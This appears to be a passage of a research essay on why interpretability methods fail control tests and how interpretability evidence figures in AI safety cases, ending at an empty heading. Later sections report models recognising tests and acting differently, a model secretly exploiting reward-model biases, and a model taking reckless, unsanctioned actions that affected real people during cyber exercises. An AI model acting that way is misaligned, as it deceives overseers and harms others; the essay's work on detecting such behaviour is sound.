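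A method's own features don't always predict how it will behave, because the network's architecture matters too. In Nie and colleagues' analysis of random networks, DeconvNet produces noise when the network has no max-pooling. Adding max-pooling makes it behave much like Guided Backpropagation, because the pooling layer mostly selects units that responded positively to the image, restoring a condition that DeconvNet had dropped.

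The sign-pattern method deserves a closer look, because it is the most recent pass and its result seems so decisive. It feeds a language model one token at a time and records only whether each activation is positive or negative. For a concept such as animals, it takes up to 50 example tokens and scores every activation by

(1 + |p⁺ − p⁻|) / 2,

where p⁺ is the share of example tokens for which the activation is positive and p⁻ is the same share for the other tokens. If the shares are 90% and 30%, the score is 0.8. A concept counts as discoverable if its best activation scores at least 0.75. With trained weights, nearly all of the 175 concepts qualified in each model. With random weights, none did in Qwen 3.5-4B or Gemma 3-4B, and 11 did in Mistral 7B. A version that looks for concepts without labels found one in 200 attempts on the random Mistral and none on the others. That one grouped "widely",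 "itched", "installed", "EqualTo" and "adding".

The method searches thousands of activations for the best one, so it has the search feature and should be at risk. An activation picked in advance would score 0.5 on average by chance, but the best of 2,560 would score higher. With 50 tokens, p⁺ varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.07. The luckiest of 2,560 activations should be off by roughly 3.7 standard deviations, or 0.26, which gives a score of 0.63. Search did no harm here because the paper also scores 100 random sets of tokens to measure how high scores go by chance. For the trained Qwen model, 95% of those sets scored below 0.646. The random Qwen model averaged 0.608, which is about what chance alone would produce.

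Still, the control was easy to pass. If the weights were fully random, as the description suggests, the embeddings were random too, and "cat" and "dog" entered the network as unrelated vectors. No method could then have found a concept of animals, because the activations contained no information about one. The method also finds most of the concepts in the trained embeddings alone: all 175 in Gemma and in Qwen 3.5-4B, 170 in a larger Qwen model and 163 of 171 in Mistral. A harder control would keep the trained embeddings and randomize the layers above, as Heap and colleagues did in one of their variants. Random layers preserve their input well, so the method would probably still find some of the concepts. The paper also doesn't explain why the trained models score lower in this experiment than in its main results (0.801 instead of 0.874 for Qwen 3.5-4B).

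### Is non-identifiability the common root?

Méloux and colleagues propose a single cause for most of these problems. They argue that the data don't determine the explanation, so the method's arbitrary choices decide which one it produces. Methods that only observe a network suffer from underspecification, because many explanations can fit the same observations. When a method intervenes on the network, the problem is overdetermination, since large networks contain redundant pathways and several may be sufficient for the same behaviour. The more explanations a method allows, the more likely it also is that a spurious one will fit.

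They make this precise by treating an explanation as a simplified model that answers questions about the network. An interpretability task then consists of a distribution μ of questions, a class of permitted explanations, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. The expected error of an explanation e is

L(e) = average over questions q from μ of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q).

The task is identifiable if only one explanation has the lowest error, apart from differences that everyone agrees to ignore. Suppose a network has two pathways, A and B, and either can produce the right output alone. A circuit with only A and a circuit with only B are then equally good if they are judged only on reproducing the output. Removing A from the network distinguishes them, because the network still works through B, as the B-only circuit predicts, while the A-only circuit predicts that it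 will fail. Asking richer questions or narrowing the class of explanations can therefore reduce the ambiguity.

This account fits causal abstraction and circuits very well. It also fits SAEs, where several designs explained about 67% of the variance in artificial data but recovered almost none of the true features, and the natural language autoencoder that could swap "Paris" and "Tokyo" without making reconstruction worse.

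Non-identifiability does not describe Guided Backpropagation's failure well. Méloux and colleagues expect non-identifiability to appear as high variance, and they want researchers to report confidence sets for their explanations. But Guided Backpropagation is a fixed formula that gives exactly one map for a given network, image and class, so the confidence set would contain only that map. The method's problem is insensitivity, meaning that many different networks produce nearly the same map.

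A network's reasoning can be called non-identifiable from its saliency map, because different networks can produce the same map. This is a legitimate use of the term, but it restates the point about invariances that Adebayo and colleagues had already made, and uncertainty estimates would not fix the problem. Scoring pixels is also ambiguous if the scores only have to add up to the class score. For a two-pixel image with a class score of 5, (5, 0) and (2, 3) would both be acceptable. This ambiguity may help explain why so many saliency methods coexist, but it doesn't explain why Guided Backpropagation ignores the last layers, since that method never tries to make its scores add up to the class score. Méloux and colleagues say that identifiability is for now "just a conceptual analogy" in interpretability, because the field has not yet stated its tasks formally.

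Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, offer a diagnosis that suits saliency maps better. They treat an explanation as a statistic of a function, much as a mean is a statistic of a dataset. Both reduce something complicated to a few numbers, and both are well defined whether or not they are useful. To be useful, an explanation needs an interpretation, a clear link to a question that people have. A counterfactual explanation has one because it shows what would have to change for the prediction to be different. Methods that score features are all presented as measuring importance, yet their results disagree so much that they can't all be measuring the same thing.

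On this view, Guided Backpropagation is a well-defined statistic, but nobody had specified a question for it to answer. But a missing interpretation doesn't predict failure on a randomization test. Grad-CAM passed, although Bordt and colleagues count it among the methods without a clear interpretation, and IIA failed despite having a clear definition and purpose. Non-identifiability and missing interpretations are both real problems, but neither has to explain all seven cases.

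### When structure in a random network is real

A similar result on a random network can be correct, though all five predictors treat it as a bad sign. When Méloux and colleagues ran 300 film-review sentences through a BERT with random weights, several of the main directions of variation in its activations correlated with sentiment, perhaps because those directions still reflected words like "awful".

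The sparse structure that random transformers preserve may be specific to language. Heap and colleagues think chess could be different, since a useful concept such as a knight fork need not be rare, as most words are. This would help explain why SAEs on a random chess model did poorly, but the chess study also used a stricter score, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

What a failed control shows depends on the claim being tested. Activations can contain the identity of a word in both trained and random networks, but a random network cannot have learned a concept of authority.

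### How far to trust the comparison

The table covers only seven failures and three passes, and the failures were included because they failed. Many methods have presumably passed a control without anyone writing a paper about it, so their design features are missing. Whoever fills in the table also knows the outcomes already, and could use an entry like "partly" to make a favoured predictor look good. A feature assigned at random to seven of the ten methods would match exactly the seven failures once in 120 times, but a chance match is more likely here because the table has five features, each with flexible boundaries. The comparison therefore shares two faults with the methods it examines, because it searches over several candidates and relies on judgements of what looks plausible.

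A fairer test would be to write down predictions before running a control. For example, pass-through and capacity together predict that a natural language autoencoder trained on a random network would still reconstruct activations fairly well, with descriptions that mostly restate the text. If explained variance instead fell to nearly zero, we would have much less reason to rely on these two features.

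## How long the failed methods stayed in use

On 8 October 2018, Adebayo and colleagues released the saliency tests that Guided Backpropagation failed, almost four years after Springenberg and colleagues introduced the method. In 2026, the *Algorithm Descriptions* for Captum, Facebook's interpretability library, still listed it. The other methods that failed control tests also remain in use, in some cases with better controls.

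How long a method stayed in use depends on whether one counts citations, new applications or software support. Citations are easy to count, but they include criticism. Nie and colleagues and Adebayo and colleagues both discuss Guided Backpropagation to criticize it, so its citations could rise because it failed. New applications are closest to the ordinary meaning of use, but counting them requires reading each paper to find out what the maps were for. Software support is easy to date but shows only that people can use a method. Guided Backpropagation still had software support in 2026, but there is much less evidence of new applications.

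### Dates for the seven cases

| Method | First paper | First warning | Main control test | Years from first paper to test | Latest documented use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 2014 | 2016 | 2018 | 4 | 2026, in software |
| Relevance propagation | 2015 | 2019 | 2019 | 4 | 2021, extended to transformers |
| Probes | By 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2 or more | 2026, with control labels |
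| Attention weights | No single paper | 2019 | 2019 | Unclear | 2026, to explain errors |
| Sparse autoencoders | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 | 2 | 2026, to compare models |
| Distributed alignment search | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 | 2 | 2026, on GPT-2 Small |
| Verbalizers | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 | 1 | 2026, in audits |

The dates are publication years, so an interval of two years could mean just over one year or just under three. Earlier warnings may exist for some methods. The last date for relevance propagation comes from *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, which cites two 2021 papers that adapted the method to attention heads.

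A late date in the last column doesn't mean the method was misused. The 2026 probing study used control labels designed to detect a shortcut. The audits used natural language autoencoders, which did not exist when Li and colleagues tested the earlier verbalizers.

### Guided Backpropagation in software and teaching

Captum's entry for Guided Backpropagation explains the calculation and links to the original paper, but doesn't mention the randomization tests. Captum's source code has one warning about the method, on how to write the network's ReLUs so that the special rule takes effect. The example beside it computes scores "for class 3", although the method's maps hardly depend on the class in ordinary ReLU classifiers.

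Readers could still find a warning in Captum's entry for deconvolution, a related method. The entry links to Mahendran and Vedaldi's 2016 paper, which showed how little such maps depend on the neuron they are supposed to explain. Captum also offers two metrics for judging explanations, infidelity and sensitivity. Both perturb the input, so neither replaces a test that randomizes the model.

Xplique's *Guided Backpropagation* page and the front page of PAIR's *Saliency Library* also show how to run the method and give no warning. SoftwareMill, a software company, built an explainer on top of Captum's version. The explainer's users may never open Captum's documentation, so a warning added there might not reach them.

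The documentation for MATLAB, a programming environment, warns users about Guided Backpropagation. MathWorks' *Investigate Classification Decisions Using Gradient Attribution Techniques* teaches the method but calls its use "under debate", cites the 2018 tests and recommends the unmodified gradient as probably more reliable. The MATLAB code in *compare gradient attribution maps* includes a function for randomizing layers. In its example, a photograph of a dog, only the unmodified gradient's map changed significantly when the last layers were randomized. One photograph is weak evidence, but users can repeat the test on their own network with a few lines of code.

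University courses cover both Guided Backpropagation and its problems. *Lecture 3* (AlRegib and Prabhushankar, 2023) lists it among gradient-based visualizations. Slides for a Cambridge course on explainable AI include the tests by Adebayo and colleagues and the observation that the method's maps look much like an edge detector's output.

### Chest X-rays

A misleading map could do the most harm in medical imaging, and researchers there took up the tests fairly quickly. In June 2020, 20 months after the original paper, *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* applied weight and label randomization to a network that detects pneumonia. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) followed in August with a larger study, *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, which Adebayo co-authored.

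Arun and colleagues tested eight saliency methods on two sets of chest X-rays, one for pneumonia and one for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). They randomized the weights of an Inception v3 network from the top layer down until no trained weights were left, then used SSIM to compare the new maps with the originals. Five methods failed on the pneumothorax images and two on the pneumonia images. Integrated Gradients and XRAI, which builds its map from whole regions of the image, failed on both.

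Guided Backpropagation passed on both, while the plain gradient failed on pneumothorax. One would expect the opposite from the 2018 results, but the design of the test probably explains much of the difference. Arun and colleagues judged the maps only after randomizing every layer, including the early ones, which do affect Guided Backpropagation.

The test used a separate threshold for each method, which was the average similarity between 50 random pairs of its maps from the trained network. A method passed if its maps from the randomized network were less similar to the original maps than that. Chest X-rays look fairly similar, so a method that traces the image may produce similar maps for different patients, which makes its threshold easy to meet. Gradient maps are noisy and may differ a lot between patients, which makes their threshold strict.

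The study also measured how well the maps located the disease by calculating the area under the precision–recall curve. This score is high if a map marks the diseased area and little else.

| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Same average mask for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The average mask marks where the disease usually appears, without using the patient's own X-ray. Guided Backpropagation was not significantly better than this mask on pneumothorax and was worse on pneumonia. For pneumonia, its maps from the trained network differed enough from its maps from a random network to pass the randomization test, but they were no better at locating the disease (p = 0.6).

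Every method failed at least one of the study's criteria. Arun and colleagues recommended that anyone who wants to locate a disease train a network for that task. They also complained that many clinical studies relied on saliency maps without noting their limitations.

*Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* (2024) praised XRAI and other methods for their focused, clinically interpretable maps of brain tumours and COVID-19, although XRAI had failed both randomization tests run by Arun and colleagues. But on one of the paper's measures, random masks sometimes beat established saliency methods.

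In research on tissue slides, methods that passed tests in 2018 appear to dominate. *AI in Histopathology Explorer for comprehensive analysis of the evolving AI landscape* reports that 28% of studies used explainability techniques, most commonly class activation maps and variants such as Grad-CAM (53%). Grad-CAM's good test results may partly explain its popularity, but its maps are also easy to read, and a count of papers can't show how much each reason mattered.

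### How far the tests spread

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review by Nauta and colleagues, provides the best early count of how explainable AI papers evaluated their methods. It covers papers published at twelve major conferences from 2014 to 2020. Of the 312 that introduced a method, 33% evaluated it only with examples, 58% used some quantitative evaluation, and 22% tested it on people. The share that relied only on examples fell over this period.

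Few of the quantitative evaluations were control tests. The next table shows how many of the 361 papers the review lists for each of several kinds of check.

| Check | Papers |
|---|---|
| Comparing the explanation with domain knowledge | 62 |
| Removing or adding features in order of importance | 31 |
| Explaining a different class | 6 |
| Randomizing the model's weights | 5 |
| Training on random labels | 3 |

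About twelve times as many papers checked whether an explanation agreed with what people already believed as checked whether it depended on the trained weights. The true number of randomization tests was probably higher than five. The review did not cover appendices, where authors often put such checks. It also included only papers with a form of "explain" or "interpret" in the title, which excludes *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* itself. The test became well known only in late 2018, when most of the period had already passed.

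Newer counts measure different things, so they can't show a trend. For example, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues asked in their survey about sanity checks in general, which include more than randomization, and their sample was small.

*Position: Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* (Zhou, Huang and Li, 2026) examined 3,575 genomics papers from 2010 to 2025 and found that 86% used a single interpretability method. Nearly half relied on visual inspection to validate the results, and only 2.81% ran laboratory experiments. Most reported one to three successful examples and did not mention failures. A language model extracted these facts, and its answers agreed with a human check in 98% of cases on a sample of 100.

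Zhou and colleagues applied five methods to three genomic models that predict where certain proteins bind to DNA. The rank correlation between any two methods' scores averaged below 0.4. For two of the five proteins, the regions the methods marked as important almost never overlapped with the known binding sites. It was still easy to find individual sequences where a method worked perfectly, so three good examples in a paper are very weak evidence that a method works in general.

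One set of minimum standards for interpretability in genomics includes random importance scores and shuffled DNA sequences as negative controls. Both are useful, but neither shows whether an explanation depends on what the model learned. Researchers could meet these standards without ever testing their method on an untrained network.

Some applied papers do run the weight randomization test. *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* (2026) checked two kinds of map. Randomizing only the last block of the network changed the predicted class for between a third and two thirds of the images, but the maps from a method called LeGrad still correlated above 0.93 with the originals. The paper therefore showed the other kind of map, which had passed. *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction* (2026) included weight randomization among four measures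 computed on all 47 of its test patients, because three illustrated cases would not have been an evaluation. These papers show that the tests have reached veterinary and medical research, but not how common they are there.

### Shorter intervals in language-model research

The saliency methods in the timeline went about four years before their main control test, while the three newest methods went one or two. Part of this difference arises because the table includes only methods that have already been tested, so a verbalizer from 2024 can't show a gap longer than two years by 2026. If a sparse method from 2023 first fails a control in 2030, the average for its generation will rise.

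There are still good reasons to think researchers now test methods sooner. In 2014 they had no standard randomization test for explanations, but in 2023 they could copy one. Bricken and colleagues and Geiger, Wu and colleagues included random networks as controls in their 2023 papers, so there was no delay before the first controls.

But researchers may ignore even an early control. Bricken and colleagues' control had already exposed the problem with auto-interpretability scores, but Heap and colleagues didn't make it the subject of a paper until 2025.

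Researchers responded faster to Korznikov and colleagues' tests with frozen and random dictionaries. Shi and colleagues mention the result in the introduction to their survey of superposition and include a section on baselines and negative controls. In the same year, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) ran a random-dictionary control on their own finding in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*.

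Chen and colleagues wanted to know what fine-tuning changes inside a language model. They used a sparse autoencoder to build a graph of latents that are active together, then measured how far the graph moved. Three of their controls are worth copying:

- **Repeated training.** Fine-tuning moved the graph by 0.057–0.061, but two fine-tuned models that differed only in their random seed were already 0.034–0.038 apart. More than half of the apparent effect could therefore have come from comparing any two runs.
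- **The original model.** In the reinforcement-learning version, a few latents received a large share of the graph's weight, which might have looked like an effect of that training. But the top 1% already received 42.7% in the original model.
- **A random dictionary.** The effect of fine-tuning was still detectable with random directions in place of the trained ones. The finding therefore doesn't depend on one particular autoencoder, but it also isn't evidence that the autoencoder's learned features are meaningful.

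They are also cautious in their statistical claims. With four repeated runs, their comparison cannot give a p-value below 1/5, however large the effect, so they base their claim on the size of the effect and its replication on a second model. They also withdrew an earlier conclusion about another training method after finding that the result depended on the type of GPU used to build the graphs.

### Why the methods persist

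Of the possible reasons the failed methods stayed in use, their attractive output has the most direct evidence. Arun and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which ophthalmologists and optometrists rated Guided Backpropagation highly. MathWorks' documentation, despite its warning, notes that the method highlights a dog's eyes and nose more clearly than the plain gradient does. In genomics, relying on visual inspection favours any method that reliably produces a convincing picture. This evidence doesn't measure how many people chose a method for its looks, but it shows that experts like pictures from methods that have failed other tests.

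Software probably also helps keep these methods in use, since a method that takes one line of code is easy to try. The libraries show that Guided Backpropagation is available, but not how often people choose it. It is also not a default, because users have to select it by name. Comparing how often people call the method before and after a library adds a warning would be much better evidence.

The evidence that failed methods stayed in use because research communities were separate is mixed. The tests reached medical imaging within two years, with help from one of their inventors. Genomics still had little systematic evaluation in the papers up to 2025. This may be because the field is distant from machine-learning research, or because researchers believe that agreement with known biology is enough validation.

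Some users can defend continuing with these methods because disputes about them remain unsettled. Someone who read only Arun and colleagues' randomization results would prefer Guided Backpropagation to the plain gradient, while MathWorks' documentation recommends the opposite. Yona and Greenfeld's objections also gave researchers grounds to doubt the original conclusion. But these disputes can only explain the choices of people who know about them. Most of the genomics papers used one method without justifying the choice, which looks more like habit than a considered position.

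### Continued use and misuse

Whether a later use of a failed method is a mistake depends on its purpose. Guided Backpropagation is a poor choice for a doctor who wants to know why a network diagnosed pneumonia instead of another disease, but it may still help someone who studies what the early layers detect. A researcher who uses it as a baseline doesn't need its explanations to be correct.

Guided Grad-CAM is a borderline case. Its Grad-CAM part is a sensible way to choose a region of the image, but the fine lines within that region come from Guided Backpropagation, so they aren't reliable evidence of how the network reached its output.

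Maps used to locate objects also don't have to be sensitive to the final layers, because one can compare them with the object's true position. Mahendran and Vedaldi got a modest benefit from such maps on ordinary photographs. On chest X-rays, Guided Backpropagation located disease no better than a fixed average mask, so it is a poor method for that task regardless of what its maps depend on.

Anyone counting misuse would therefore have to record what each paper claims its maps show. The cattle study would count as careful use because it presents the maps that passed as a record of what each model responds to, and notes that no veterinary specialist had checked whether they fall on a lesion.

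## Interpretability evidence in safety cases

A company that plans to release a powerful AI model may need interpretability to help show that the model has no dangerous tendency that everyone has missed, which is more than the cattle study required. That argument belongs in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

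*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "this model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack". The evidence might be that the model failed a set of hacking tasks. The argument connects the evidence to the claim, for example by explaining that the tasks were easier than a real attack, so a model that fails them would also fail at a real one.

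*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0, a method for building safety cases and judging how much confidence they deserve, to a case that a model could not add to the risk of cyberattacks. A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of the case. In this example, one defeater is that the testers may not have got the model to perform at its best. The paper recommends that people outside the company help look for defeaters, since developers have blind spots about their own systems.

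Barrett and colleagues also calculated how confidence in part of a safety case depends on confidence in its components. A small fragment of their case had seven components, all of which had to hold. Assuming the components are independent, 95% confidence in the fragment required about 99.3% confidence in each, because 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With 90% confidence in each, confidence in the fragment would be only 48%. They note that the requirement might be lower if several different lines of evidence supported the same claim, and interpretability could supply one of them.

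Few published safety cases have used interpretability evidence. Of the 112 studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed, six explicitly used mechanistic evidence, which explains how a model produces its behaviour, and the reviewers inferred that four more did. Forty-two explicitly used behavioural tests. The review covers work up to August 2025, so it misses the most recent practice, and it includes some studies that aren't about AI.

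### Interpretability in Anthropic's risk reports

In November 2024, Anthropic published *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, a set of thought experiments about the evidence a developer would need to argue that a more capable future model would not carry out sabotage. One sketch relied on interpretability, another on monitoring and restricting the model, and the third on the incentives that training creates.

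In 2025, Anthropic wrote a real risk report as a trial. Two teams reviewed it, and both agreed with its conclusion about the level of risk but doubted some of its arguments and evidence.

Interpretability is less prominent in the later reports than in the 2024 sketch. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims about misalignment, and none of their headings mentions interpretability. Claim 3 is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". Anthropic supports this claim with experience with earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and the alignment assessment, a set of tests for unwanted goals and behaviour. The interpretability evidence is part of this assessment.

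One of the main uses of interpretability evidence in safety cases is to address a defeater, or reason to doubt the argument: a model that recognizes a test may behave well only because it is being tested. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore includes a separate claim that the model could not undermine the assessment, with a section on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The August report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

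### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic audited Opus 4.6 before releasing it in February 2026, using natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to describe the model's activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported several comparisons from the audit and from follow-up experiments on the same model.

| Experiment | Comparison | Explanation that the comparison makes less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Changing "reward" to "penalty" in a description | Adding a random vector | Any disturbance would have changed the model's answer |
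| Measuring evaluation awareness | 50 of the company's own coding sessions | The descriptions mention tests whatever the text |
| Steering towards evaluation awareness | Steering away from it, and no steering | Any disturbance would have raised measured awareness |
| Explaining why the model switched language | Mentions of other foreign languages | The descriptions mention foreign languages at random |

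In the experiment with the random vector, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited the NLA's description of one token, changing it to describe even numbers as penalized, and used the edit to steer the model, as in the rabbit example. This made the model give odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did, and every answer was still a number.

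This is good evidence that the edited words had roughly their ordinary meaning at that token. It is much weaker evidence about descriptions of other texts. The behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt and did not appear when the researchers used the public version of the model.

To measure evaluation awareness, the team took 50 random tokens from each response and asked a language model to grade the NLA's description of each one. They counted the response as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. With this rule, a grader that wrongly flagged 1% of descriptions would flag about 40% of responses, so measuring false alarms on ordinary use was important.

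The rule flagged 2 of the 50 coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The team treated this 4% as an approximate noise floor. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its output. The 5% threshold is weak because 2 in 50 is compatible with a true rate of about 0.5% to 14%, but some results were well above it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a rate of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and below 1% on real conversations with users.

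Text inversion remains a possible explanation, because the NLA might have recovered enough of the benchmark's text to recognize the benchmark when Opus 4.6 had not. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower measured awareness, but it also changed the text, so this result doesn't rule out text inversion. The steering results are harder to explain by text inversion, because the prompts stayed the same. They show that the NLA can detect a direction associated with testing after researchers add it, but not how strongly the model represented testing without steering. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that an NLA has little ability to draw conclusions the model had not, because it receives only one activation at a time, but they call this speculation.

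The audit was most convincing where it led to evidence that did not depend on trusting the NLA. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions referred to the user as a native Russian speaker well before the model wrote any Russian. The researchers suspected faulty training data, looked for it, and found foreign-language prompts that had been translated into English but paired with untranslated answers.

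### The newest system cards

Developers describe their tests of a new model in a system card. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model represented these actions as transgressive while carrying them out. In its July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic said it had assessed Fable 5, the general-release version of Mythos 5, as posing "very low alignment risk".

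Some of Mythos 5's most serious behaviour was found elsewhere, in hacking exercises set by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The model had internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. In September, after disclosing this and other incidents, Anthropic rated alignment risk "low" instead of "very low" in its card for Fable 5.1.

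The June card had already described reckless actions and linked them to the model's internal states, so these events aren't evidence that interpretability missed the problem. They show that a correct finding about internals may have little effect on a risk rating if nobody has decided beforehand how much it should count. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes a similar complaint about the November card for Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that the risk of misalignment remains low, but thinks such ratings are ultimately based on impressions once the company has collected its data.

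The November card also adds a measure of evaluation awareness, which *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines in detail. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from the automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

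The blog post's main objection is that the card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes behaviour. Suppose an audit finds bad behaviour in 2% of transcripts, and the model never misbehaves in the 43% where it reacts to the test. The rate in the remaining 57% is then 3.5%, which is higher but perhaps still tolerable. The audit could be far more misleading if the model recognizes precisely the scenarios in which it would otherwise do the most harm, and readers can't tell from the 43% figure alone which situation they are in.

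The figures for different models are also hard to compare without more controls. The rise to 43% could mean that the newer model reacts to tests more often, or that the tools have become better at finding such reactions. An investigator looking for a link between an internal state and a choice may also find a plausible one by chance. Running the same procedure on ordinary conversations, and on transcripts paired with another transcript's activations, would show how often that happens.

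### What finding nothing is worth

The earlier cases mostly compared a trained network with one that had lost some or all of what it learned. A release decision depends on distinguishing a safe trained model from an unsafe one. A method might correctly detect knowledge of computer security in a trained model but not in a random network. It would pass the randomization test, yet give the same result for a helpful model and for one that intends to misuse that knowledge.

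Often the developer also wants to support a claim of absence, for instance that an audit found no sign of deception. The value of such a result depends on how often the audit would find nothing in each kind of model. The likelihood ratio is

P(nothing found | safe model) / P(nothing found | unsafe model),

and multiplying the odds that the model is safe by this ratio gives the new odds.

| Safe models with nothing found | Unsafe models with nothing found | Likelihood ratio | Even odds become |
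|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 1 to 1, or 50% |
| 90% | 30% | 3 | 3 to 1, or 75% |
| 90% | 5% | 18 | 18 to 1, or 95% |

In the first row the audit has no value as evidence, although it gives nine out of ten safe models a clean result. In the second row it is useful, but it leaves a one-in-four chance that the model is unsafe.

Barrett and colleagues calculated a much higher standard. If the absence of a hidden flaw were one of their seven components, it would need 99.3% confidence, or odds of about 142 to 1. If the odds started even and 90% of safe models passed the audit, it could miss only about 0.6% of unsafe ones. If other evidence had already raised confidence to 95%, the audit could miss up to 12%. Interpretability evidence is therefore much more likely to complete a strong safety case than to make one alone.

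An audit can miss something because nobody looked in the right place. NLA descriptions are long, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. In a test where Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer, the descriptions of their 50 sampled tokens indicated less awareness of being tested than the model had expressed in writing. Even the descriptions of tokens right next to those written statements didn't mention a test.

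Reviews of ordinary transcripts can also miss incidents. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems and found three. The search had missed another set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which contained a fourth case.

### Testing the audit on flawed models

Researchers can estimate how often an audit misses a flaw by trying it on models they have deliberately trained to have one. These models, often called model organisms, are positive controls. Similarly, a laboratory checks that its test can detect a disease by running it on a blood sample with a known infection.

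The NLA study included such a control, the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that secretly exploited reward-model biases. Anthropic reports that an automated auditor with an NLA but no access to the training data identified this hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts. Auditors without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The NLA improved detection, but at least 85% of the audits that used it still missed the motive.

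If the auditor never made the same accusation against an innocent model, a failed audit would have a likelihood ratio of 1/0.85, or about 1.2, and would raise the probability that a model is innocent from 50% to about 54%. This may slightly understate the method's value, because the auditor had to find the underlying motive and got no credit for noticing something suspicious. Repeating the audit would help if the attempts were independent, since 20 attempts with a 15% chance each would succeed at least once 96% of the time.

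Repeated audits may well not be independent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained this NLA on a layer near the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned individual biases but never the reward model behind them. An auditor of a new model wouldn't know which layer to choose, and repeating the audit 20 times on the wrong layer would produce the same failure each time.

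The choice of flawed model matters at least as much. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to each have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of bringing up submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They also trained 96 "students", fresh models that learned a quirk only by imitating another model's answers.

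An activation oracle, a verbalizer that answers questions about activations, identified the quirk in 41.1% of tests on the directly trained models and 16.3% of tests on students. Its accuracy was even lower for some groups, including 10.8% when the researchers worked the quirk into a model's original direct preference optimization (DPO) data instead of adding it afterwards. DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and developers often use it as the last stage of training. The next table converts these rates into likelihood ratios, on the generous assumption that the oracle never reports a quirk in a clean model.

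| How the model got its quirk | Quirk identified | Likelihood ratio of finding nothing | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% | 1.70 | 63% |
| Imitation of a trained model, all students | 16.3% | 1.19 | 54% |
| Quirk worked into the original DPO data | 10.8% | 1.12 | 53% |
| Imitation of a model given DPO afterwards | 6.0% | 1.06 | 52% |

A developer who tested only on the easiest models would overestimate the value of a clean result. The usual remedy, mixing examples of the quirk with unrelated data, didn't reliably make the quirk harder to find. Across eight comparisons on one family of models, oracle accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and hardly changed in four.

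Szablewski and colleagues suggest that directly trained models are easy to read partly because their training data is written in an unnatural style, which a student model doesn't inherit. Their best results generally came from comparing the flawed model's activations with those of the original, but an auditor of a new model may have no flawless original to compare it with. All the models had about a billion parameters and harmless quirks. Deception in a large model could be easier or harder to detect, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to it directly. They are still a good reason to distrust a detection rate based on only one method of building flawed models.

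Small numbers of positive controls also limit the conclusion. If an audit catches the planted flaw in all 10 models, the true miss rate could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 5%, the audit would have to catch the flaw in 59 out of 59 models. Those models would also have to resemble models with flaws that nobody planted, which are the real danger, and nobody knows whether they do.

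### Amodei's test and Nanda's extra layer

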